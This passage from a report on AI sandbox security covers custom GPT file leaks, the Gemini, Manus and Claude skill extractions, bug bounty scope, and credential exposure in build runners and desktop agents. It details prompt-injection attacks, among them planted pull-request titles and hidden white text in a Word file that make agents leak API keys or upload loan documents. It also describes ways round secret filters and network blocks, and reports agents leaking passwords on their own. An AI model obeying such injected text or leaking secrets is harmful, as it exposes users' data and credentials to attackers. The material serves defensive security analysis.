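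Four files per GPT is also a small sample, and the four results may not be independent. Eleven of the 12 GPTs disclosed either all four files or none. Each instruction may have been nearly certain to hold or fail in its setting, or the model's first answer may have largely determined the others, much as ChatGPT kept running commands for the blogger once it had run one. In the second case, each cell of the table is closer to one observation than to four. Even if the four attempts were independent, zero disclosures would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to 53 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If they amount to a single attempt, the limit is 95 percent.

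All three instructions had already prevented the download in a real GPT, but two of them failed to protect any of the files in three of four new settings. A builder therefore can't assume that an instruction that works in one GPT will work in another. The results are too limited to show that the short ban is safe, or even that it is the best of the three.

A user can also ask more than once. If an instruction fails to protect a file in a quarter of attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is about a 94 percent chance that at least one of ten tries will succeed. The builder would have no way of noticing, because builders cannot view users' conversations with their GPTs, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. The CISPA team describes such instructions as an effective countermeasure. They take little effort to add and may deter someone who asks once, but on this evidence it would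 be a mistake to rely on one to protect a confidential document.

### What OpenAI has changed since

The percentages describe ChatGPT in 2024. OpenAI acknowledged the team's report and has since replaced the models that GPTs ran on at the time. For instance, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A newer model might follow a protective instruction more reliably, or it might be better at copying a file on request.

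The sandbox route may also have changed. In a 2026 forum post, *Custom GPT code interpreter doesn't work on non-creator accounts*, a user described a GPT that ran code for everyone until its builder added a knowledge file, and then ran code only for the builder. The user thought this was a bug, and it may have been. If OpenAI did it on purpose, it would be a crude but effective fix, because other people could no longer run code in a sandbox that held the builder's files.

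OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. People with personal accounts can no longer create them, and the standard retirement date is December 11, 2026, with an extension to February 2027 for some workspaces. Their replacement is the plugin, a package of instructions and connections to other services. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, builders may be able to move a GPT's published instructions and knowledge into a plugin. New plugins in a company's workspace start private, and OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that people who could use a public GPT will not necessarily have access to its replacement. Both limits reduce the number of strangers who can ask for a file.

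They don't change what happens once someone has access. According to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*, a plugin can include skills, the instruction folders that Willison found in ChatGPT's sandbox. If a builder's documents are in such a folder and the plugin's users can run code that reads it, they can copy the documents, as users of GPTs did.

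## Providers' own files: what was extracted and how providers responded

A provider's own files are a simpler case than a builder's documents, because the company that owns them also decides what goes into the sandbox. Users have copied such files from Gemini, Manus, Claude and ChatGPT. The providers mostly accepted this, and Google had planned for it. But Google objected to the extraction of some of the files two researchers took from Gemini, more because of how those files got into the sandbox than because of what an attacker could do with them.

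### Gemini's 579 MB program

In 2024 Google held an event in Las Vegas where security researchers attacked a preview of the next version of Gemini, its AI assistant. *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) describes how Carta and Justin Gardner copied a large internal program out of the sandbox. The work won them the event's award for most valuable hacker.

Gemini could write a Python program and offer the user a button to run it. The user could edit the program before running it, so Carta and Gardner could run any Python they liked without persuading the model. The sandbox used gVisor, and Google offered up to $100,000 for an escape from it. Carta and Gardner didn't try to escape. A member of Google's security team had suggested looking inside the sandbox for data that wasn't supposed to be accessible.

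The researchers had no command shell, only a version of Python that Google had compiled specially. It still included Python's standard file tools. They used these to list folders, with each file's size and permissions, and found a 579 MB program. When they tried to print the whole file as base64, the sandbox hung until it timed out. They then tried several ways of sending data over the network, but every connection failed.

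In the end they read the program in pieces of about 10 MB, or about 60 pieces for the whole file, and printed each piece as base64. They automated this with a tool that intercepts web requests and repeats them with small changes, then joined the pieces on their own computer. The network block stayed in place throughout but did not prevent the extraction.

### Approved code and unapproved definitions

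The program contained other files, which a standard tool extracted as folders of Python source code from google3, Google's internal code repository. Some of this code passed Gemini's requests to services such as YouTube, Google Maps and Google Flights. One file contained a string of random characters that, according to a comment, was there to detect attempts to dump the script. Presumably a filter could detect copying by searching printed output for the string. Encoding the output in Base64 would have hidden the string from a simple filter.

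Google's security team had reviewed the Python code well before launch and explicitly approved it for public exposure, so its disclosure was less serious than it appeared. The detection string was left over from an earlier effort to prevent printing, and Google had seen no reason to remove it.

A search through the program's text then turned up protocol buffer files, or proto files, that Google had not approved for disclosure. Google uses these files to describe the structure of its data, listing the fields in each message and their types. One file defined the categories Google uses to classify user data, and others dealt with credentials, permissions and identities in its internal systems. Google treats these definitions as highly confidential, although they contain no user data and knowing what a credential looks like doesn't let anyone log in.

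An automated build step had added the security definitions to the program. The step adds them whenever it detects that a program might need them to enforce internal rules, but this program didn't. The security team had checked what it believed would be in the sandbox, which didn't include these definitions.

An attacker might well have found the source code more useful than the definitions, since it showed how the sandbox communicated with Google's services. But Google had already accepted that people would read the source code, so the first finding told it nothing new about its exposure. The second finding revealed a gap between the files that Google had reviewed and the files that it shipped. Another automated step could have put a password in that gap. (The 2026 leak of the source code for Claude Code was a packaging error too, though it involved no prompt.)

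### Runtime code from Manus

In March 2025, when Manus was still an invitation-only preview, a user posting on X as Jian asked it for the sandbox's runtime code and received it. Jian found that Manus appeared to run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with 29 tools and an open-source program called Browser Use, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025).

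Yichao Ji, the chief scientist at Manus, replied publicly and confirmed the basic design. Ji said that the code in the sandbox was only lightly obfuscated, or made somewhat harder to read, and that its only function was to receive commands from the AI agents. Ji also said that Manus used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. In its launch video, Manus had mentioned only "several distinct models".

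If Ji's description of the code was right, the disclosure created little security risk. Each Manus task runs in its own virtual machine, so having a copy of the program that receives commands does not let anyone send commands to another user's machine. The disclosure mainly hurt Manus commercially. Before then, the company had revealed little about its technology, and now competitors and customers could see how much of the product depended on another company's model.

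Ji distinguished this code from the system prompts that people claimed to have extracted. Users of Manus talk only to an "executor" agent, which has no access to the details of the agents that handle planning and knowledge. Ji said that prompts obtained through jailbreaks, wording that gets a model to ignore its rules, were therefore usually hallucinated. The reasoning is sound, because an agent can't disclose text it never received, though the claim was also convenient for the company.

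### Skill files in Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic improved Claude's handling of Office documents in autumn 2025. When Jesse Vincent, a programmer, asked Claude about the "skills" behind the feature, it readily described a folder of them. Willison (2025) reported in *simonw/claude-skills* that he asked for a zip archive of the folder, received it, and published the contents. They included instructions for working with PDF, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, and dozens of Python scripts, such as one for filling in PDF forms. Willison wrote that Anthropic had made the files visible "presumably deliberately".

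Six days later, Anthropic announced skills as a product feature and opened a public repository for them. In *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, Willison (2025) admitted he had inadvertently preempted the announcement. The repository includes a set of document skills, which Anthropic invites people to install in Claude Code. The release supports Willison's guess. Anthropic could have decided to publish because the files were already out, but six days is a short time to prepare a launch.

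The same request worked on ChatGPT that December. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly adopts Anthropic’s modular skills framework to boost agent capabilities* credits the discovery to a user named Elias Judin. ChatGPT's instructions for PDFs were to convert each page to an image and inspect it, and to extract plain text only as a last resort, because extraction loses details such as tables and diagrams. They also banned a particular type of hyphen. Willison found that the files looked very similar to Anthropic's, so the archive also revealed that OpenAI was adopting a competitor's idea.

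A rival could save some work by copying these instructions, since OpenAI or Anthropic has presumably tested which advice produces good documents. But the model has to read the instructions to follow them, and in both products it reads them as ordinary files in the sandbox, so Anthropic lost little by publishing its own.

### Two reports from 2026

Kloster (2026), an independent researcher, reported a much larger extraction in *Complete Claude.ai Sandbox Snapshot Exfiltration via Artifact Download*. Working on a phone, Kloster asked Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model available, to copy the sandbox, and downloaded an archive of 915 files through the normal interface. Claude refused three requests, including one for a tool to test firewall rules. By Kloster's account, it had already done riskier things before refusing, such as running compiled code in system folders and reading an access token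 from a process.

Kloster called the result a complete snapshot from which an attacker could build an exact replica, but Kloster's own inventory suggests that this is an exaggeration. It lists only two files under system libraries, including a program that Kloster had compiled, whereas a sandbox with the software described would need thousands. An attacker could fill many of the gaps by installing the same public packages, so a replica is still plausible, though not an exact one.

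The access token is more concerning than the other files because it was a credential, which the sandbox used for outgoing network connections. Kloster argued that an attacker could reuse it elsewhere or forge new ones. Reuse is plausible, since the token reportedly stayed valid for four hours and was not tied to one container, but Kloster did not test it against any outside system. Forging new tokens would require the private signing key, which is not in the inventory. Kloster's report includes no response from Anthropic.

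The other case involved ChatGPT's download service. In early July 2026, a researcher known as zer0dac described a way to get files from outside the folder the service was supposed to offer. According to Rankiteo's *ChatGPT File Download Flow Vulnerability Could Be Abused to Access System Files* (2026), ChatGPT at first refused to give the researcher a link to download an uploaded file, but provided one after the researcher claimed to have deleted the file by accident. The request behind the link contained the file's path, which the researcher could edit.

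This exposed a path traversal flaw, a common bug in web applications in which a path starts in a permitted folder and then leads back out of it. The service apparently accepted the path because it started in a permitted folder, and a later stage followed it to a different part of the system. The researcher's example was the file listing the sandbox's user accounts. On a modern Linux system that file contains no passwords, and any program can normally read it, so ChatGPT could probably have printed it anyway.

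Rankiteo rated the attack as having no consequences. ThreatCluster's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Allows Access to System Files via Download Mechanism* (2026) said that users were at risk until OpenAI fixed the flaw, but neither account describes a way to reach another user's files. OpenAI redesigned the download process. As with Gemini, the fix was sensible even though the disclosed files did little damage, because a service that fails to check a path to a harmless file will also fail to check a path to a sensitive one if it ever runs where such files exist.

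### What the bug bounties cover

Bug bounty programs pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Their rules are a fairly good guide to which disclosures a provider considers a fault, because the provider has to decide in advance what it will pay for.

In 2024 the rules of OpenAI's security bounty put code execution inside ChatGPT's sandbox out of scope and called it an "intended product feature". Anyone who thought they had run code outside the sandbox had to submit the kernel version as proof, and OpenAI published the version they would see if they were still inside. In *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, Willison considered this a more useful description of the tool than the official documentation.

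After exploring the sandbox, Figueroa went to Bugcrowd hoping for a reward of up to $20,000 and discovered the exclusion. OpenAI has since raised the maximum to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. Some users took a similar view to OpenAI's. In a thread on its developer forum, *Hijacked the OpenAI Assistant Code Interpreter Successfully?*, someone who had obtained a list of internal files asked whether this was a security concern. Another participant replied that OpenAI knew about it and that "there's not any damage you can do" in a sandbox.

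The exclusion covers running code and does not mention the files that the code can read. But OpenAI also excluded the content of model responses unless it had a verifiable security impact on a service covered by the bounty. A printed copy of an instruction file has no such impact, but a request that reaches OpenAI's internal network might. SecurityWeek describes a flaw that allowed such requests, which Jacob Krut found while building a custom GPT. The feature that connects custom GPTs to outside services did not properly check the web addresses that users supplied, so Krut could make ChatGPT query an internal address that outsiders can't normally reach.

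In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that pose a real risk but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It accepts reports of model outputs that return proprietary information related to reasoning, and of vulnerabilities that expose other proprietary information (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks remain out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that the program follows the security bounty's rules with some additions, so the exclusion for sandboxed code may well apply here too.

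It is therefore unclear whether a file from the sandbox could qualify. A skill file that OpenAI put there on purpose most likely would not, while confidential definitions added by mistake, as happened at Google, might. An outside researcher would have trouble telling the two apart, since even Gemini's approved code contained a device to detect copying.

Anthropic's public bounty policy, dated May 2026, covers vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code and excludes the content of model responses. It does not mention files in Claude's sandbox. Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sends reports of directory traversal (also called path traversal) to the company's disclosure policy for conventional security flaws. Anthropic therefore has a clear channel for reporting a bug like the one in ChatGPT's download service, but not for reporting an archive of Claude's skills.

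The May 2026 policy also forbids researchers from downloading or keeping any data they collect. That rule is normal for a company's servers but awkward for a sandbox, where users are meant to download files. Read literally, it would prohibit an extraction like Kloster's even if every file were harmless. Kloster reported deleting the files afterwards. Anthropic could clarify this by stating which parts of the sandbox it expects users to read, much as OpenAI did in its note inside ChatGPT's sandbox.

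### Harmless files as a map for attackers

Even a file that contains no secrets can help someone attack the system. Figueroa made this objection about ChatGPT, and Kloster extended it. An attacker who tests exploits in the provider's sandbox leaves traces in its logs. With a list of the installed software and its versions, the attacker can build a copy at home, look up known flaws, and practice there for as long as it takes, so the provider might see one short session instead of weeks of failed attempts.

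Gemini provides some evidence for the objection, because Carta and Gardner learned from the extracted code how programs in the sandbox sent requests to Google's services, and then learned to write such requests themselves. They also noticed that a sandbox a user started with the button could not reach those services, while one that Gemini's agent started for a task could.

They therefore used prompt injection in the agent's planning stage to try to make it run their code in the better-connected kind of sandbox. This occasionally worked, with help from Google's security team. The code also included a message handler that looked as if it might read files on Google's internal infrastructure, which would have been an emergency. Google investigated and found that requests from the sandbox could not reach that handler.

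The extracted files led the researchers to what looked like a way in, but Google's protection didn't depend on keeping those files secret. According to Carta, Google treats code in the sandbox as untrusted and filters every request to outside services.

Providers could not hide much from attackers. Programs must be able to identify and locate their libraries, so any code in the sandbox can collect most of the same information. gVisor is open source, and attackers can install the public software in an image on their own machines. Kloster proposes making the system folders read-only, which would prevent tampering, but users could still read them. Kloster also proposes blocking system files from downloads, but users could still print them. Kloster's advice to remove internal addresses and shorten the life of tokens is better because it leaves less to find.

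How much a file helps an attacker depends on what kind of file it is, and so does the defense:

| What the user copies | How it could help an attacker | What has to protect the system |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | They show how the model handles documents, which could help someone hide instructions in one | Limits on what a misled model can do |
| Software lists and versions | They point to known flaws and allow practice on a copy | Prompt updates and strong isolation |
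| Code for calling internal services | It shows which requests the services might accept | Checks made by the services themselves |
| Definitions of internal data | They reveal how other systems are organized | Access controls on those systems |
| Credentials | They grant access directly | Keeping them out of the sandbox |

Credentials correspond to the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, which has to stay secret. For the other files, the principle is sound but assumes that the remaining defenses work. Isolation software has bugs, and an attacker who has to search for one without knowing the sandbox's layout will probably take longer and be easier to detect. A provider gives up that advantage when it lets users read its files.

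The researchers did not use the copied files to escape from a sandbox in any of these cases. That is only weak evidence that the files are safe, because someone who did break in that way might not publish it. That possibility is a good reason to leave out files the sandbox doesn't need, such as Gemini's security definitions. It doesn't justify leaving a file in and trying to keep users from reading it, because several of these extractions took little more than a request for a zip archive.

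## How a disposable sandbox differs from a machine that holds secrets

Someone who asks Claude for its instruction files learns how Claude fills in PDF forms. The same request to an assistant on a programmer's laptop could return the password to a customer database. The copying works the same way, but the laptop is a secret-bearing environment, meaning that its files, variables or memory hold credentials or other people's confidential data.

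### Content and authority

Unlike an ordinary document, a credential gives anyone who reads it the power to act, until it expires or someone revokes it. A copied price list tells a competitor only the prices on the day of copying, whereas a copied database password lets its holder read every record the account can open, including records added later, and possibly change or delete them.

GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed credentials, draws this distinction when discussing three flaws in Claude Code that Anthropic patched in 2025. Two of them let a malicious code repository run programs on a developer's machine. The third let it redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server, along with the developer's API key, the credential that identifies the paying customer. The first two got higher severity scores, but the stolen key gave the attacker access at the victim's expense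 for as long as it stayed valid, even after the attack ended.

Documents and credentials also need different controls. A company can filter documents by each user's permissions before they reach the model, as the identity company Auth0 recommends, so that only finance staff see finance files. That doesn't work for the agent's own database password, because no user should see it. Auth0 adds that no error appears when a secret enters the model's context. The harness may record the command that read the secret, but nothing flags that command.

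A leaked password is in one respect less of a problem than a leaked price list, because the company can cancel the password and issue a new one. But someone has to notice the leak and act on it. Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, cites a 2025 Verizon report that put the median time to fix a leaked secret in a public repository at 94 days. Deleting the sandbox doesn't solve this, because a key that someone copied out of it keeps working until its owner cancels it.

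A file's name doesn't always show whether it holds secrets. Some programmers paste keys into the instruction files they write for coding agents, which are much like the skill files in Claude's sandbox. Radware's *The New .env* measured this in public repositories and found that the keys included passwords for live databases and access to payment services. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a key this way, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. A reviewer who treats all instruction files as harmless would miss these keys.

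### What sets the size of the harm

The harm from a leak depends mostly on whose data it exposes, how much a stolen credential allows, how long that credential works, and how many people the leak affects.

A user who prints their own spreadsheet harms nobody, but giving a stranger the same printout harms the user and perhaps the customers listed in it. Disclosing a custom GPT's files to a stranger can similarly harm the GPT's builder and the publisher of a textbook uploaded to it.

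Credentials vary widely in what they allow. The password that Willison found in ChatGPT's container belonged to an account named "reader", which suggests that it could download software packages and do little else. By contrast, GitGuardian writes that a 2026 flaw in Amazon Q, Amazon's programming assistant, meant one configuration file "inherited a full cloud identity". An attacker with such an identity could do anything its owner could do in the cloud, which for some developers includes deleting the company's servers.

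The network token that Kloster reported from Claude's sandbox lasted four hours. An attacker would have more than 500 times as long to use a key that stayed valid for 94 days, Verizon's median. Short lifetimes help less against an automated attack, though, because a program can use a key within seconds of receiving it.

The number of people a leaked credential affects depends partly on where it is stored. If a provider builds a key into the sandbox image, every new sandbox contains a copy that any user of the product can take. If that key opens a service that all those users share, one leaked copy can expose all of them. A token that a user uploads for a single task is in one sandbox and usually opens one person's account.

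### Four environments compared

The table compares typical arrangements for four common places where an assistant may run code. However, a badly prepared chat sandbox can hold more secrets than a carefully kept laptop.

| Environment | Where secrets usually sit | Who can influence the agent | What a leak can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat sandbox | Environment variables for internal services, the user's uploads, tokens for connected services | The user, invited collaborators, authors of files and pages the model reads | Mostly one user's files, unless the sandbox holds a shared credential |
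| Developer's laptop | Configuration files, environment variables, keys in the home folder, memory of open programs | The developer, authors of downloaded code, packages and web pages | The developer's accounts and, through them, the employer's systems |
| Automated build runner | Environment variables, memory of parent processes, a cloud metadata service | The project's maintainers and, on a public project, anyone who can propose a change or report a bug | Keys that can alter the software and reach everyone who installs it |
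| Company agent connected to internal data | Stored logins for connected services, mounted folders, the agent's settings | Employees and anyone who can send a message or add a document to a connected system | Records about customers and staff |

The code an agent runs inherits any passwords in the environment variables, unless someone removes them first. On laptops, many secrets also sit in ordinary text files, such as the .env file where projects often keep their passwords. Knostic, a security company, says access tokens are also common in the settings for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Attackers know to look in these places. Sonar analyzed malware that searches for more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths, and persists through the sessions of AI coding agents. Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its code repositories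 after hackers planted malware in them, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. The malware collected people's credentials when they opened the code in a tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI.

A provider that lists every file in an image can still miss some secrets that code inside can obtain. A program that has loaded a password holds it in memory, where other programs under the same account can sometimes read it. A cloud metadata service is a network address that a rented machine can query for information about itself. On many clouds, the response can include temporary credentials for the machine's account, which don't have to be stored in any file.

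A mounted folder appears among the sandbox's files but is stored on another machine, so deleting the sandbox leaves the folder and any changes the agent made to it in place.

Agents that employees build in customer databases and project trackers raise a further difficulty. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that these agents often run on the employees' own credentials and that they bypass the controls companies place on devices and accounts. Such an agent may be able to open everything the employee can, even when its task is narrow.

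The agent may also take orders from the wrong people. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) describes an exercise in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks with agents that had email accounts, chat access, files and a command shell. In some cases the agents obeyed people who were not their owners, or disclosed sensitive information. The exercise produced eleven case studies, which show that these failures happen but not how often.

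### Keys in a build runner

A build runner is a machine that automatically tests or checks a project's code, for example whenever someone proposes a change. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, offers runners through GitHub Actions. On a public project, strangers can propose changes, called pull requests, or open issues to report bugs. Maintainers increasingly have AI agents read both.

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan described an attack on three such agents and named it "Comment and Control". Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped test it. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account, which describes an indirect prompt injection where the planted text is the pull request or issue itself. On two of the agents, posting the text starts the agent, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for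 a victim to open anything.

The simplest case involved Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that looks for security flaws in proposed changes. It copied the pull request's title into Claude's prompt, and the process that ran Claude inherited all of the runner's environment variables. Guan put instructions in a title, and Claude followed them, including the project's Anthropic key and a GitHub token in its findings. The tool then posted those findings as a comment on the pull request. The same text appeared in the run's log, where an attacker could collect it with less chance of being noticed. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own API key in a public comment on an issue.

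GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack, because GitHub had added three defenses around the model. One removed sensitive variables from the shell in which Copilot ran commands. A scanner checked Copilot's changes for credentials before it published them, and a firewall limited the addresses it could contact. Guan got past all three:

- The filter cleaned only the shell. The program that had started the shell and a helper process still had the full set of variables, and code in the shell could read them.
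- The scanner looked for the usual form of a GitHub token, so it missed an encoded copy.
- The firewall had to allow GitHub, and Copilot sent the encoded text there as part of an ordinary proposed change.

Four credentials came from the helper process alone. This attack needed a victim to assign the issue to Copilot, but the victim could not see the instructions because they were in a comment that GitHub does not display.

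The Copilot case is the clearest reason to assume that process memory, as well as files, can be disclosed. GitHub had correctly identified the variables as dangerous and removed them from where the agent worked, but they remained in another process on the same machine, where the same account could reach them.

All three companies confirmed the findings and made modest fixes. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and blocked the command that Guan had used, but said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google added protective instructions to the system prompt, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. GitHub called the exposure a known limitation of its design and said it was exploring ways to restrict it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties,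 then kept quiet* points out that none of them published an advisory, so people on older versions may not have known of the risk.

Guan objected that other commands can read the same variables, so blocking one achieves little. He did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, but the objection is convincing because Roy's list of forbidden commands had the same weakness. Guan advises giving each agent only the tools and secrets its job requires. For instance, an agent that summarizes bug reports doesn't need a token that can change the code.

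The number of exposed projects is harder to estimate. By default, GitHub withholds secrets when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of a project, though some maintainers override this. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in build runners, reports that a September 2026 search found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub mentioning Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code Action. That count shows how common these agents have become, but not how many of them hold secrets and read text from strangers. *GitInject* also describes a related attack in which an outsider's pull request adds a configuration file that the agent loads as trusted guidance about the project.

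A disposable machine can still hold secrets. GitHub's hosted runners are disposable virtual machines, and each job normally gets a new one. This prevents one job from leaving files behind for the next, but GitHub provides the secrets again every time a job needs them.

### A folder mounted from the host

A sandbox may also expose secrets that nobody meant to put in it. The first version of Claude Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic described this version as "mapping in just the data you explicitly added to your session" (Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*). In Anthropic's similar product for companies, the agent can read and change anything inside the folders the user attaches, according to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*. A user would reasonably conclude that everything else was out of reach.

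In July 2026 the security company Accomplish AI reported that, on Macs, Claude Cowork's virtual machine had a writable connection to the Mac's file system that reached well beyond the attached folder. Only the permissions inside the virtual machine kept the agent away from the other files. The researchers shared one folder and gave Cowork a single short instruction. The agent used a known flaw in Linux to become root, and could then read and change files elsewhere on the Mac. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* reports that the files within reach could have included cloud credentials and keys for logging in to remote servers. Accomplish AI estimated that about half a million Mac users ran Cowork in this way.

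Techzine calls this an escape, which is a fair description of the result, since the agent reached files the user had not shared. The agent became root inside the virtual machine, where the Mac's files were already mounted, so it did not have to break the barrier between the virtual machine and the Mac. Under the disclosure assumption, which covers whatever root can read, the whole mounted file system would have counted as exposed before anyone found the Linux flaw. It is safer to mount only the folder the user chose, and to make it read-only if the task allows.

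Techzine says that Anthropic classified the report as "informative" and released no specific patch, while 9to5Mac describes the flaw as patched. They may be referring to different things, because a fix for the Linux flaw came out in mid-June and Anthropic later made Cowork run in the cloud by default.

*Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC* (Legouge, 2026) reports that new Cowork tasks on Anthropic's Pro and Max plans have run only in the cloud since October 6, 2026, though users can still finish tasks they began locally. Rieseberg says that each session now gets its own sandbox, and that the desktop app fetches any file the session needs from the user's device. This gives the sandbox narrower access than a mounted file system would, because the app can check each request, but any file it fetches is still readable once it is in the sandbox. Rieseberg's stated reasons for the change were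 battery life, disk space and the ability to keep working while a laptop is closed, so security may not have been the main motive.

### What "it runs in a sandbox" leaves out

When a company says its agent runs in a sandbox, it is describing the barrier around the code, not what else is inside. Two sandboxes can have the same isolation software and network rules, but if one holds a sales spreadsheet and the other holds an administrator's key to the sales system, a leak from the second is far worse.

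For example, NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw, an assistant that can work continuously and write code, in a sandbox with strict rules about which programs may contact which addresses. In *Thinking Outside The Box*, Pearl (2026) found that OpenClaw's credentials and API keys sat in a plain text file inside that sandbox. In Pearl's tests, a user asked the assistant to build on publicly available software without knowing it was malicious. The software sent the file's contents out by a permitted route, and Pearl wrote that "the sandbox behaved exactly as configured".

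NVIDIA replied that the scenario was outside the scope of its disclosure program, because NemoClaw exists to limit the damage from this kind of attack. Pearl disagreed. NVIDIA has a point, since the test did not harm the host machine, which an assistant without a sandbox could have damaged. But the stolen keys gave access to accounts elsewhere, and no barrier around the container could protect those accounts. NemoClaw was an early test release, and Pearl had to change several settings to make it work, so the result is weak evidence about later versions, but the mistake of putting keys next to the code is not limited to NemoClaw.

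A buyer who wants to know whether an agent is safe has to ask the provider what data the code in the sandbox can read, who owns that data, and who can give the model text.

### Leaks without an attacker

In *AI Insider Threat*, McDaniel (2026) points out that three American authorities on the subject, CISA, NIST and CERT, define an insider threat by a person's access rather than their intent. The definition therefore includes trusted people who cause harm by accident, such as an employee who emails a customer list to the wrong address. McDaniel argues that AI agents fit it too, and an agent with access to the list can make the same mistake.

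Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'I leaked secrets'* that in November 2026 an AI coding assistant on a routine code review could not find its configuration file, collected all of the computer's variables instead, and leaked live passwords. The assistant admitted to leaking production passwords and HR tokens after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions, though a harness log would be better evidence than the assistant's own admission. Reading a whole file to get one setting also exposes the passwords stored beside it, which the assistant has no reason to see. A tool that returned only the requested setting would have avoided this.

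A small test by Roleke suggests such behavior is easy to trigger. Roleke put realistic but fake secrets in six software projects, placed the projects in containers, and asked several coding agents to look around and help with the setup. Every agent leaked at least one secret in every project, on every run. The rate could be lower for other tasks because this request invites an agent to open configuration files, but it is an ordinary request on the first day of a project.

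Agents can publish what they read. The security company Irregular gave agents routine jobs in a simulated company. When it asked for LinkedIn posts based on internal documents, an agent published passwords, according to AI Productivity's *AI Agents Leaked Passwords and Disabled Antivirus Without Being Asked To*. Irregular had told the agents to "creatively work around any obstacles", which probably made them less cautious than usual, but nobody had asked for passwords or planted instructions in the documents.

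Sometimes the harness causes the leak, and the model's judgment hardly matters. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command. If the developer chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the approved command in a settings file in the project's folder, often word for word, including any password. A developer who later publishes the folder exposes the password. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) describes how the security company Apiiro discovered this.

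InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026) reports that Apiiro found the file in 103,617 public repositories, and that 1,122 of the copies, about 1 percent, contained real secrets. (InfoQ gives 1,122 as the number of secrets, not files.) GitGuardian found 31,088 secrets in 23,276 repositories, and 5,343 of the secrets, about 17 percent, still worked when it found them. The number of working secrets is a much better measure of the danger than the total, because an expired key gives no access. Anthropic's documentation advises developers to keep the file out of their published code, and the company is considering a built-in scan for secrets. Anyone whose key has already leaked needs to replace it, because deleting the file leaves a copy in the repository's history.

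The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026) tested agents for accidental leaks in twelve routine tasks, such as helping a new employee get started. They distinguish a lack of data awareness, such as failing to treat a password as sensitive, from a lack of audience awareness, such as failing to tell colleagues from outsiders. The distinction is useful because a scan for passwords can catch some failures of data awareness, but it can't detect content that is fine for one audience and harmful for another.

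The largest accidental leak of content in 2026 may have been of that second sort. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the agents posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organizations to public GitHub pages. Some of the screenshots showed billing records. A scanner that looks for keys in text would not have flagged a picture of an invoice, and the companies had no key to cancel afterwards.

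## How sandbox contents reach third parties

A sandbox that contains no passwords can still hold data worth stealing, because users upload their own documents, such as contracts, tax returns and medical results. The assistant can also save private data there. *Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack in which Claude looked up the user's most recent conversation and saved it as a file in the sandbox.

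Users can read all the files in their own sandbox, and should be able to. To read them, an outsider must get the model to follow their instructions and then have a path out of the sandbox, unless the outsider's sandbox and the user's share a service that lets data pass between them.

### From a Word document to a stranger's account

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a complete attack in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The victim had connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates. The victim also had a Word document, of the kind people share on online forums, that looked like a skill for real estate work. The document contained extra instructions in white one-point type on a white background, with almost no space between the lines.

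The victim uploaded the document and asked Cowork to analyze the property files with the new skill. Claude extracted the document's text, including the hidden part, because text extraction ignores size and color. The hidden part contained a command for Claude to run and the attacker's API key. Claude ran the command, which sent the largest file in the folder, a loan estimate, to the attacker's Anthropic account. The file included partial Social Security numbers, and the attacker could then ask Claude questions about it.

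Cowork never asked the victim to approve anything, and the interface showed the full command only to someone who expanded its entry. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku in this attack. In a separate test, it got Opus 4.5, which has a better record of resisting injections, to leak customer records. One failure isn't enough to estimate how often Opus 4.5 would fail, but it is a good reason not to rely on the model alone.

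Cowork's virtual machine blocked connections to almost every internet address. Researchers have found several ways around restrictions like this, and these methods require different defenses.

### Data hidden in name lookups

To connect to a website, a program first uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn the site's name into a numerical address. The sandbox sends the name to a server called a resolver, which passes the query along until it reaches the server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner controls that server and can see the full name being looked up. If a program looks up a made-up name that starts with a patient's surname and ends with the attacker's domain, the attacker learns the surname, even if the program doesn't connect to anything afterwards.

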